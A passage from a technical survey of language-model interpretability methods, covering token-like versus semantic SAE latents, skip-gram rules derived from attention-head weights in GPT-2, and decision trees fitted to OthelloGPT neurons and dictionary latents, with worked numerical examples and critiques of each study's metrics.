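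Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on exam questions from many subjects. In Pythia 160M, the high-level activations grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the low-level activations, like those of a Matryoshka SAE, grouped them more by part of speech. In Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers predicted a question's subject more accurately from the new latents than from those of the other SAEs. The model's state therefore already contained semantic information, but these results don't show how much of the state is semantic, because a loss that rewards slow-changing latents will tend to find them.

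Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted semantic latents directly in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained several types of SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, using the same text and 65,536 latents for each. Their new types encode the average state over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens instead of the state at each token. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE. For each latent, they showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated it, without revealing the type of SAE or the activation values.

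A latent passed if one semantic or functional concept covered at least six passages and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and local grammar.

| Type of SAE | What it learns to reconstruct | Latents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | The state at each token | 17.2% |
| Temporal | The same, with the added term for adjacent tokens | 16.8% |
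| Mean-Chunk | The average state of a chunk | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk (three settings) | The average state of a chunk and of a neighbouring chunk | 29.5–34.4% |

With 1,000 latents per dictionary, sampling error is two or three percentage points, so the gap between token and chunk SAEs is real. Surface rules do not necessarily explain the other 83% of BatchTopK latents, because latents with no recognisable pattern also fail. The judge may also have misclassified some of the failures. If a latent fires on one common word in a 128-token passage and the word isn't marked, the judge could easily find no pattern.

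Wang and colleagues say that token-level objectives reward details of wording. The Mean-Chunk result fits this, but averaging also changes the SAE's input. A word that occurs once in 128 tokens contributes less than 1% of the average, while a topic can contribute at every token. Averaging therefore removes much of the information about individual words before training starts, which explains part of the higher share of semantic latents.

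The Temporal result is more awkward for Bhalla and colleagues, because their added term didn't raise the share. But only a fifth of the Temporal latents are meant to be high-level, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 200 of them. Separate pass rates for the two groups would test the method better. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes learning a timescale for each latent, which would avoid fixing the size of the high-level group in advance.

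Randomised transformers, which have learned nothing, provide better evidence that training an SAE can produce token-like latents by itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) measures how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. SAEs trained on randomised models still seem able to learn single-token latents. This makes sense because each layer adds to a running state that begins as the current token's embedding, and even random layers leave some of that embedding in place. Training the transformer does affect the latents, since those in the trained model become less tied to single tokens with depth.

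But the SAE can't be the whole explanation either, because OPT's token detectors and GPT-2's unigram neurons are parts of the models themselves and were found without one. Cho and colleagues also deleted single-token latents from running models and found that the model's score for the token dropped in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. However, for this test they chose latents whose directions lie close to a token's embedding. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same embeddings to score the next token, so some drop is almost automatic in those models.

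Models probably carry the current token through every layer, and an SAE then uses far more latents to represent it than its importance to the model justifies. If so, the share of token-like latents in a dictionary is a poor estimate of how much of the model's computation follows token rules.

### Why the percentages have no common scale

| Study | Counted among | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
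| Voita and colleagues | All neurons, OPT-66B | Fires on a few tokens almost always, and on almost nothing else | 0.2% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | Latents in layer 8, GPT-2 small | Fires on at least one lone token | 76% |
| Cho and colleagues | Latents in all 12 layers, GPT-2 small | One word dominates the 20 strongest activations | 0.12% |
| Wang and colleagues | BatchTopK latents in layer 21, Qwen3.5-9B | No semantic concept, or a surface rule is enough | 83% |

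These conditions differ in what they test as well as in how strict they are. Dooms and Wilhelm require only that a latent fire on some token, whatever else it fires on. Voita and colleagues also require that a neuron fire on little else, counting all its activations. Cho and colleagues consider only the strongest activations. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, would meet Dooms and Wilhelm's condition if *Bridge* alone activated it a little. It would fail Voita and colleagues' test because it stays off for most bridges, and probably Cho and colleagues' too because its activations are spread over three words. Wang and colleagues would class it as a surface rule, since their definition includes names.

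Small changes within one test affect the count nearly as much. Cho and colleagues' count for GPT-2 small falls from 7,171 latents at their loosest setting to 148 at their strictest. Most of the drop comes from requiring the token to start a word, which alone cuts the count from 4,227 to 364. They report the 364 as 1.48% of latents because they divide a total from twelve layers by the number of latents in one layer. The table gives 0.12%, which is the share of latents in all twelve layers.

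The way an SAE produces its activations can also change the count. In the LlamaScope dictionaries for two models with 8 billion parameters, Cho and colleagues' activation test found almost no single-token latents. They attribute this to a conversion step that altered the activations. A test of the latents' directions found 2,872 across 32 layers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a different measure, the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens.

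Trends with depth are easier to compare, because each study applies the same test at every layer. Unigram neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the first two layers, and nearly all of Cho and colleagues' GPT-2 latents are in layer 0. In the randomisation study, the trained model's latents become less token-specific with depth. The pattern is weaker in Gemma 2 2B, whose single-token latents are spread over more layers.

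## Rules read from the weights of attention heads

All the rules so far came from texts on which a unit fires, or from a researcher's guess about those texts. Friedman and colleagues instead calculate rules from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. They work on attention heads because a head's arithmetic splits into pairs of latents, one at an earlier token and one at the current token. They can also use the weights to find conditions that keep a latent from firing, which they couldn't find from examples of it firing.

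### Two scores for a pair of latents

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. At each token, a head divides its attention between that token and all earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. It copies some information from each of these tokens in proportion to the token's share, and outputs the sum of the copies.

Three matrices control this. W_Q turns the state at the current token into a query, W_K turns the state at each available token into a key, and W_V selects the information to copy. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a raw score, then converts the scores to shares:

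share of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(score)

The exponential strongly favours high scores. A token whose score is 3 points above another's gets about 20 times the share.

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of every head, and the rules have to predict the latents of these SAEs. To describe a head's input, they used public SAEs with 24,576 latents. If the state at each token is a sum of input latents, both of the head's steps break up into small terms:

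scoreᵢ = Σ f_q(x_t) · f_k(x_i) · A(q, k), where A(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

activation = σ[Σ shareᵢ · f_k(x_i) · V(k)], where V(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

x_t is the state at the current token, and x_i is the state at token i. Each f is the activation of an input latent, and each d is that latent's direction. The list u contains the weights that the output SAE uses to compute the activation of the latent under study, and σ sets negative results to zero. The first sum runs over all pairs of input latents, and the second over all tokens and input latents. The formulas leave out constants and the SAE's reconstruction error.

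The value score V(k) measures how much the output latent's activation rises when the head copies from a token where input latent k is active. The attention score A(q, k) measures how strongly latent q at the current token directs attention to a token where k is active. Both scores depend only on the weights.

If both scores are high, they give a skip-gram rule, [k] … [q], meaning that the output latent should fire when q is active at the current token and k was active earlier. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already split attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents in case studies. Friedman and colleagues wanted to automatically build a full list of rules for any latent and measure how well the list predicts when the latent fires.

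There are about 604 million possible pairs of input latents, so the method first narrows the search to 10,000. It takes the 100 input latents with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query latents with the highest attention scores. It then ranks these pairs in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. The gradient-based ranking also uses a small set of training texts. It multiplies each pair's attention score by a factor of 1 and measures how much the output latent's activation would change if that factor changed slightly.

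### "If … then" worked by hand

The first-layer latent that fires on *then* after *If* has these highest-scoring pairs, shown with the product that the weight-based ranking uses:

| Earlier token | Value score | Current token | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.0082 |
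| Both | 0.108 | pos69 | 0.074 | 0.0080 |

Suppose the *If* and *then* latents each have an activation of 5 where they are active, and the text has 30 other tokens with a score of 0. The score of *If* is 5 × 5 × 0.132 = 3.3. Its share of attention is then e³·³ / (e³·³ + 30), or about 47%, and the output latent's activation is 0.47 × 5 × 0.139 ≈ 0.33. At a current token that has no interaction with *If*, all 31 tokens get equal shares and the activation is about 0.02. A small negative constant in the SAE would reduce that to zero.

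The first pair explains most of what this latent does. Ranking by weights alone can include rules that never match the test texts, as the last row of the table shows. The label *pos69* apparently stands for the 69th position in a text, but the test texts are only 64 tokens long. The weights contain many such pairs, and finding out which ones occur requires data.

### Absence rules

Another first-layer latent fires at the end of web addresses. Its skip-gram is [://] … [com], with a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. It fires on the last token of `http://video.cnbc.com` but not on that of `http://twitter.com`. This is because the weights give *com* a higher attention score with *twitter* (0.097) than with *://*, and the value score of *twitter* is slightly negative (−0.007). Friedman and colleagues call a latent like the one for *twitter* a distractor. They call the resulting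 condition an absence rule, meaning that the output latent fires on [://] … [com] unless *twitter* is also present.

*Twitter* suppresses the latent mostly by reducing the attention on *://*. Suppose again that every relevant input latent has an activation of 5, and that the address has ten other tokens with a score of 0. The output latent's activation is then about 0.25. Replacing one of those ten tokens with *twitter* lowers it to 0.14, and nearly nine tenths of the drop comes from the smaller share of attention on *://*. With input activations of 10 instead of 5, the output activation drops by 91%, because the exponential magnifies differences in the scores.

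A reader couldn't infer this rule from a list of the latent's firings. All the examples would be web addresses from sites other than Twitter, so they would reasonably write "end of a URL". Negative examples help only if they include a Twitter address, and random text rarely does.

Friedman and colleagues estimated how common absence rules are by taking the best skip-gram for each output latent and searching the input dictionary for a distractor, an entry with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. Over a fourth of first-layer latents have a distractor according to the paper's abstract, and over a third according to its introduction. The share grows with depth, and over all layers most latents have one.

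However, the criterion is lenient. The search chooses the earlier-token latent mainly for its value score, so other latents may easily attract more attention. If four of them do, and each is equally likely to have a positive or a negative value score, at least one will qualify as a distractor 94% of the time. Many of these distractors will rarely appear in the same text as the skip-gram. In the data, 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained the distractor, depending on the layer. The criterion also excludes some real absence rules. If the value score of *twitter* were +0.007, the word would not qualify as a distractor, but it would still lower the activation in the first calculation by about a third.

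Friedman and colleagues checked the effect in two ways. In natural text, examples with a distractor had lower average activations than examples with only the skip-gram. For first-layer latents, they also found the token that most strongly activates each distractor and inserted it at the start of texts that contain the skip-gram. The output latent's average activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy. This is better evidence than the natural examples, which may differ in other ways, but any inserted token takes some attention and shifts the positions of the tokens after it. Inserting neutral words in the same place would show how much of the drop is due to the distractor.

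### Counting rules

Some latents depend on how often a word has occurred. Friedman and colleagues show one in the first layer that fires on *games*. The text with the highest activation, 0.79, contains the word four times. The next contains it three times and reaches 0.63, and two texts that contain it twice reach 0.58 and 0.51.

An attention head can count copies of a word such as *games*, even though its attention shares always add up to 1. It can do this by leaving most of its attention on another token, often the marker at the start of the text, so that each copy of *games* takes a little more away from it. If the head gave all its attention to *games*, four copies would have the same effect as one. If the marker and all other tokens together have nine times the weight of one copy, n copies get a share of n/(n + 9), which is 10% for one copy, 18% for two and 31% for four. An output latent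 with a threshold between 18% and 31% would fire only when the word has occurred several times.

A head can also compare two counts. If one word has a positive value score and another has an equally large negative one, and both attract the same attention, the output is positive only when the first word appears more often. A head could check for unclosed brackets this way, by giving opening brackets a positive value and closing brackets a negative one.

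Activating examples make a counting latent look like an ordinary token detector, since every example contains *games*. N2G would also treat the imaginary head with the n/(n + 9) share as a token detector. Starting from a text with four copies, it would restore the context only until the activation reached half its full value, which takes one earlier copy. Masking that copy lowers the activation by 45%, but N2G requires a 75% drop to count a token as important, so the rule would contain only *games*.

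There is much less evidence for counting rules than for absence rules. Friedman and colleagues found a few examples by inspection and didn't estimate how common such rules are. The four *games* texts also differ in length and subject. A simple test would be to add copies of the word to a fixed text, as in the distractor experiment.

### How well the skip-grams predict firing

For each of the 144 heads, Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on 2 billion tokens of web text. They sampled 100 latents per head, excluding any active in fewer than 100 (150 in the appendix) of 50,000 texts. They used the balanced test sets described earlier and scored one token per text.

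A list of rules predicts a firing if any rule on it matches. The predictions use only skip-grams, so the absence and counting rules don't affect the scores.

Friedman and colleagues report that a majority of latents can be described well with around 100 skip-grams each. Their plots show averages over latents, so it isn't clear how many latents reach a given score. F1 is highest in the early layers, and later layers need more rules.

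The gradient-based ranking reached a higher recall with fewer rules, but its precision was lower. Part of the precision gap may be an artefact, because a list that never predicts a firing gets a precision of 1. The weight-based ranking is more likely to produce such lists because it can fill them with pairs that never occur.

The balanced test set also makes high precision easier to achieve, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, because random negatives seldom resemble the positives. A skip-gram needs only one matching token anywhere earlier in the text, and a list of 100 has 100 chances to match by accident. If each rule wrongly matched 1 token in 5,000, and no two rules wrongly matched the same token, the list would wrongly match 2% of tokens, twice the rate that cut precision to 7% in the earlier example.

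A hundred rules is also a lot to read, but it may be less work than it sounds, since ten earlier tokens combined with ten current tokens make 100 pairs, which a person could read as two short lists. For example, one first-layer latent responds to text about cars. Its top pairs combine *vehicle*, *vehicles* and *truck* with words such as *sober*, *cruise* and *accelerate*, so a fair summary is a vehicle followed by a word about driving.

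But the top pairs don't match the latent's three strongest examples very well. One example mentions a vehicle that veers off the highway, another a sports sedan, and the third Tesla's Autopilot. Only *vehicle* is among the top earlier tokens, and none of the listed current tokens occurs in any of the three. The rules that cover these examples must be below the top ten.

### Why attention is more than a set of skip-trigrams

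Skip-gram rules go back to 2021, when Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers that have attention but no feed-forward layers. They described a one-layer model of this kind as a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams that can be read from the weights without running the model. The skip-trigram A … B → C adds a prediction to the skip-gram A … B. If A came earlier and B is the current token, C becomes more or less likely to come next.

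A small counterexample shows that this description can't be exact. Suppose a language has only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the letter after Q. No single earlier letter helps, because A, B, C and D each appear in one string that ends in T and one that ends in F.

Adding skip-trigrams together doesn't help either. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which each letter favours T over F when the current token is Q. The four strings require

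a + c > 0,  b + d > 0,  a + d < 0,  b + c < 0

The first two conditions add up to a + b + c + d > 0 and the last two to a + b + c + d < 0, so the four conditions can't all hold. A constant preference for T or F at Q would add the same amount to both sums, so it wouldn't remove the contradiction.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task:

| Earlier letter | Head 1, attending from Q | Head 2, attending from Q |
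|---|---|---|
| A | Gets almost no attention | Takes nearly all the attention, adds nothing |
| B | Takes nearly all the attention, adds nothing | Gets almost no attention |
| C | Favours T | Favours F |
| D | Favours F | Favours T |

After ACQ, head 1 attends to C and favours T, while A draws head 2's attention away from C. After BCQ, B draws head 1's attention away from C, and head 2 attends to C and favours F. The other two strings work the same way. Each head's effect depends on two earlier letters because attention to one token reduces attention to the others. Friedman and colleagues would call A and B distractors, but the search for negative value scores would miss them because their scores are zero.

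Something similar could happen in real text. For example, a head might suggest related nouns in news articles. In Python code, the same nouns might appear as variable names, and the head could attend to Python keywords instead and add nothing to the output. A table of the head's skip-trigrams would list the noun pairs but not show that they have no effect in code. Critics of the skip-trigram description therefore conclude that no entry in the table makes sense without the other entries and some knowledge of the texts the model processes.

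Defenders reply that skip-trigrams were always meant to compete for attention. They compare skip-trigrams to proteins, which bind to some partners more strongly than to others. A table of binding strengths is correct even though one protein can block another, but its users have to consider which proteins are present together. Defenders also worry that an account that depends on a particular kind of text may fail on unfamiliar text, where safety researchers most need it, while a full table of scores still applies there.

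Both positions accept that the scores are in the weights and that the scores interact. They disagree about whether a list of separate rules counts as an explanation, and the counterexample seems decisive on that point. A list of skip-grams is an approximation, and its quality depends on how often competing tokens occur together. A commenter on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculates that researchers misread an earlier toy model because they kept thinking of one-layer attention as a set of skip-trigrams.

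### Later layers, distance and several heads at once

After the first layer, an input latent can represent anything the model has computed so far, so a rule such as [latent 310] … [latent 8,200] is only as clear as the descriptions of its two latents. Replacing each latent with its own rules produces longer patterns, such as [a] … [b] … [c], but this works only if one ignores the feed-forward layers in between.

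In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku for which a rule built from tokens would have been misleading. The head attended from *Ivory*, in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated *a*, so the rule would have recorded *a … Ivory*. But the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from *chikumbuso*, the name of a Zambian nonprofit, to the *a*. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the *a* fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head apparently attends to something that doesn't fit with the current token. In 185 test sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, the head's attention from the country's name was strongest to the foreign city 98% of the time.

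Friedman and colleagues also assume that one latent at each token determines the result, and that the latents with high value scores attract attention. The first assumption can fail because attention may also depend on distance, as when a head attends to *If* only when it is nearby. The second fails for a latent that fires when the previous token is an adjective, because the head attends according to position but copies according to meaning.

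In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, without using SAE latents, and calculate how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece at each distance between tokens. One pair detects *it* followed by a linking verb such as *is* or *seems*. The query piece responds to most linking verbs, but affects the model's output mainly when *it*, *there* or a similar word came before. The pair also fires wrongly, as a skip-gram would, when a verb attends to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence.

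The same analysis casts doubt on studying heads one at a time. The pair that directs attention to recent tokens works in several heads of its layer, and removing its query piece sharply reduced that attention in all of them. If GPT-2 small also spreads rules across heads, a separate SAE for each head will find only fragments of those rules.

Researchers have also tested whether scores calculated from the weights predict what a larger model does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated attention scores for all pairs of SAE latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and selected latents that should strongly direct a head's attention. Switching off a selected latent that acts through the query changed the head's attention more than switching off a comparable unselected latent, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161. For latents that act through the key, the ratios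 ran from 9 to 37. The weights therefore contain information about later computation, but this test doesn't produce a rule for when a latent fires. The calculation also lets every latent in the dictionary compete for attention at once, while only a few are active at each token of a real text.

Competition between tokens is still the hardest part to extract automatically. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use the same sum over pairs of latents to explain single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow, the pair *banana* and *yellow* raised the attention scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another. Replacing the *yellow* latent with a *red* one in the queries changed the answer from yes to no. The method also calculates negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues have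 to find the important ones by hand. Luger and colleagues, who study one pair of tokens at a time, say they would miss any logic based on competition.

An explanation of single examples needs further testing before it can be treated as a rule. Claude's tokenizer splits *1776* into *1* and *776*, and one early head attends from the second part to the first. Judging by the latents involved, the rule seemed to cover all years from 1000 to 1999. When the team tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

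Choosing the concept first also shortens the list of rules. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. It compares a head's queries with keys that match them in one respect, such as the category of an item in a list, and with keys that don't. The difference between the two comparisons isolates the few directions that carry this match, and the method also shows how much of the attention score remains unexplained. But a person has to define each concept, so the method can't find a condition that nobody thought to test, such as the missing *twitter*.

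## Decision trees and logical formulas fitted to neurons

To fit a decision tree or a logical formula to a unit, a researcher supplies a list of yes-or-no conditions on the input, and a program searches for the combination that best predicts the unit's activation. Some of these rules get nearly perfect scores, but most of the high scores come from board games, logic problems and arithmetic, where the researcher already knows which conditions are likely to matter.

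The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers were already extracting if-then rules from the hidden units of small neural networks.

### Formulas for a sentence-pair model

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that describe neurons in a model that decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The conditions in these formulas cover which of 2,000 common words and which parts of speech appear in each sentence, and how many words the two sentences share.

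The search starts with single conditions and keeps the ten that match the neuron best. It extends each of these with one more condition, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. A formula's score is the number of sentence pairs on which it holds and the neuron fires, divided by the number on which at least one of the two happens. A score of s corresponds to an F1 of 2s/(1 + s).

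One neuron's formula holds mainly when *man* appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and it scores 0.12 (an F1 of 0.22). Another formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes *sleeping*, *alone* and *nobody* from the hypothesis. It scores 0.59 (an F1 of 0.74), but Mu and Andreas call its neuron "unclear". Most sentence pairs probably meet the second formula's conditions, so the neuron must fire very often, and the formula can match it without explaining much.

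Neurons with better formulas also tended to fire on inputs that the model got wrong. The correlation between a neuron's score and the model's accuracy when the neuron fired was −0.60, while in an image classifier it was +0.31. Mu and Andreas argue that comparing sentences properly takes more than checking for particular words, so a neuron that follows a simple word rule probably uses a shortcut from the training data. For instance, *nobody* in the hypothesis is a strong sign of contradiction in that data.

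The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises the method because Mu and Andreas didn't validate that the formulas reflect what the model does. They did use the formulas to write inputs that changed the model's predictions, which is some indirect evidence. For the image classifier, they fitted formulas only to the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the search to several ranges of activation.

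### Fitting a tree to an OthelloGPT neuron

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player can place a disc on an empty square only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

*From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes OthelloGPT as an eight-layer model with 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model receives only the list of moves, not the board, and predicts the next move. More than 99% of its predictions are legal. A linear probe on its internal state can also classify each square as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is), "theirs" or empty with over 99% accuracy from the end of layer 4.

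Researchers had already found rules for single neurons by hand. One neuron in layer 1 follows the rule "A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied" and pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule of thumb is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the model's representation of the board. Other neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

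Singh and colleagues automated the search. They described each position with 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, theirs or empty, which square the last move used, and which discs it flipped. They then fitted a regression tree to each neuron on positions from 6,000 games.

The fitting program tries every fact as the first question and chooses the one that leaves the least variance in the neuron's activation within the two resulting groups. It splits each group again in the same way, up to four questions. Each final group, or leaf, must contain at least 50 positions, and the tree predicts the leaf's average activation for every position in it.

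An example rule is "C0 is blank and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", with rows numbered from 0 as Singh and colleagues do. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1, which makes C0 a legal move. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when the rule holds and 0 otherwise, and that C0 is blank in 60% of positions, D1 is theirs in 40% and E2 is mine in 50%, all independently.

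Asking about D1 explains 20% of the variance, compared with 14% for E2 and 9% for C0, so the tree starts with D1. In positions where D1 is theirs, E2 is the best next question and raises the total to 55%. A question about C0 then raises it to 100%:

```
Is D1 theirs?
├── no: 0
└── yes: Is E2 mine?
    ├── no: 0
    └── yes: Is C0 blank?
        ├── no: 0
        └── yes: 3
```

To turn a tree into a logical formula, Singh and colleagues divide its leaves into "on" and "off" at the threshold that minimizes variance within the two groups. Each path to an "on" leaf becomes one of the formula's alternatives. This tree has only one such path, so its formula is the original rule. If a path contains both "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty", the program replaces them with "E2 is mine". A user can then enter a board pattern and get a list of the neurons that should fire on it.

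### How many neurons a short tree explains

In layer 5, the trees explain more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Layers 5 and 6 have the most neurons that the trees fit well. Singh and colleagues say that the earlier layers seem to build up the board state in a more distributed way, with many neurons contributing to each fact.

They compared the trees with two other methods that used the same facts, and both did worse. Lasso regression predicts the activation from a weighted sum of a few facts, which represents AND poorly. For the imaginary neuron above, the best weighted sum of the three facts explains only 43% of the variance, because it also predicts some activation when just one or two of the facts are true. RIPPER, an older program that learns lists of AND rules, can express the same kind of formula as a tree, so its lower F1 must come from how it searches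 for rules.

Four questions are too few to check some Othello rules. A capture of three discs in a row takes five, one each for the blank square, the three opposing discs and the player's own disc at the far end. A neuron that responds to either of two short captures from the same blank square also needs five. Suppose the first capture needs C0 to be blank, D1 to be theirs and E2 to be mine, while the second needs C0 to be blank, B1 to be theirs and A2 to be mine. If C0 is blank and D1 is theirs but E2 isn't mine, the tree has used three questions to rule out the first capture and needs two more to check the second. A deeper tree could include them, so some of the other 55% of neurons may also follow rules. Others may depend on quantities that vary continuously, or matter only in combination with other neurons.

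### Replacing and removing the neurons

Singh and colleagues then replaced neurons with the predictions of their trees, one or more layers at a time. The model's choice of legal moves stayed accurate, and its output probabilities changed little. When they set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation instead, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

This test was easier than the substitution in GPT-2, where graphs replaced every latent at once. Here, trees replaced only the neurons for which they explained more than 70% of the variance, and the rest kept their real activations. The team also left out layer 7, because simple rules describe it poorly. The result shows that the part of the replaced neurons' activations that the trees don't explain matters little for choosing a legal move.

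A more targeted test checks whether the trees identify the right neurons. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make the square legal, such as a capture along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons whose formulas hold for one of these patterns to zero, then measured how the square's probability changed in positions with only that pattern and in control positions with only the other one.

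The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block.

| Effect on the legal square | Targeted pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The largest difference is tenfold, in the last row, while the average drop differs by only a factor of two. Across all 60 squares, the shares that fall below 1% are 5.8% and 1.5%. Singh and colleagues think squares near the centre share more of their neurons.

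Removing the neurons should have some effect on the control positions even if the trees are right, because a neuron's formula can contain several captures for the same square. Removing the neurons for a diagonal may therefore also remove some that respond to the row. A bigger problem for the trees is that in nearly two thirds of targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of recognising legal moves that the trees miss.

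A tree that correctly predicts when a neuron fires also doesn't show what the neuron does when it fires. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose firing best matched "G2 was just flipped". Two of them write "G2 is theirs" into the model's state, as expected, but the other two do something else that involves G2.

### Flipped discs

Single-neuron rules have done worst at explaining disc flips. A researcher studying how OthelloGPT tracks flips found neurons that seemed to follow rules such as "the discs between this square and that one should flip". In two randomly chosen positions, a single neuron with the expected input weights accounted for the flip.

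He then tested the idea on a larger scale, with a rule for each combination of end square, direction and number of discs to flip. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was clearly higher when the rule held. In each position, he kept the activations of neurons assigned to a rule that currently held and set every other neuron in the layer to its average. If the rules explained flipping, the layer should still have flipped the right discs. But the results were no better than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where the test left many neurons unchanged.

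The particular rules or the loose way of assigning neurons to them might have caused the failure, and the researcher says his code may also have had a bug. Still, although he found promising individual neurons and many matches between neurons and rules, together they didn't reproduce the behaviour. He had more success with a rough account of the attention heads, which copy each disc's colour from earlier moves and give extra weight to moves that flipped it. Singh and colleagues say their trees can't capture this mechanism.

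### Trees for latents on a smaller board

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) fits trees to dictionary latents instead of neurons. Zhang studied a six-layer model that plays on a 6 × 6 board, training a transcoder for each feed-forward layer and an SAE for the model's state after each layer. When any one of these is inserted into the model, its accuracy on legal moves stays within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62%, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain why some latents lack a rule.

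The trees can split on roughly 700 facts, including the last six moves, the directions in which discs flipped and the number of legal moves. They can be up to ten levels deep, though most trees with an F1 above 0.99 need four or fewer. The table gives the share of latents whose tree passes each threshold.

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 |
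|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 85% | 36% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 76% | 28% | 61% |
| 2 | 10% | 68% | 21% | 64% |
| 3 | 5% | 49% | 15% | 64% |
| 4 | 4% | 58% | 10% | 59% |
| 5 | 2% | 71% | 7% | 43% |

Zhang emphasises the steady decline at the 0.99 threshold, from 58.1% of transcoder latents in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5. At the 0.90 threshold, the transcoder's share recovers to 71% in the last layer, and the SAE's share is highest in the middle layers. Latents in later layers therefore seem to have approximate rules more often than exact ones, but Zhang says most of the trees that pass the lower threshold in layer 5 are too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

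A typical layer-0 rule is "the game so far doesn't contain a move to square 8". In Othello an occupied square never becomes empty again, so this rule is equivalent to "square 8 is empty", and it can be checked just from which tokens have occurred. A layer-1 latent fires when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves, which makes it an endgame detector. A layer-4 latent fires when square 8 holds an opponent's disc.

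Singh and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the best trees in layers 5 and 6 of eight. The results may differ because a dictionary can separate facts that many early neurons represent jointly. The studies also use different models, facts and scores. Zhang argues that Singh and colleagues only reached a variance explained of about 0.8 because several features overlap in one neuron, and that latents remove this limit. But a variance explained of 0.8 can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.99, because F1 ignores how strongly a latent fires.

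Zhang's samples are also balanced between firing and non-firing positions, which inflates precision. The average live latent in the layer-0 transcoder fires on about 2.5% of tokens. At that rate, a tree that classifies 99% of both kinds of position correctly would have a precision of about 72%.

Interventions give some evidence that the rules describe what the model uses. In one position, Zhang swapped the activations of the latents for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All six of these experiments use the same game, so they don't show how often such effects occur.

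To find out why trees fail, Zhang compared each one with a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 trees. If the forest does well and the single tree doesn't, the rule is too complicated for one tree. If both fail, the list of facts is probably incomplete. Zhang reports that both fail for 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of SAE latents, and concludes that better facts would help more than better classifiers.

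Those shares may be too low. In the comparison, both methods exceed an F1 of 0.90 for about 70% of SAE latents, but in the layer-by-layer results a single tree does so for only about half. The two analyses may have used different test samples.

### Rules that fit the neurons and rules that solve the problem

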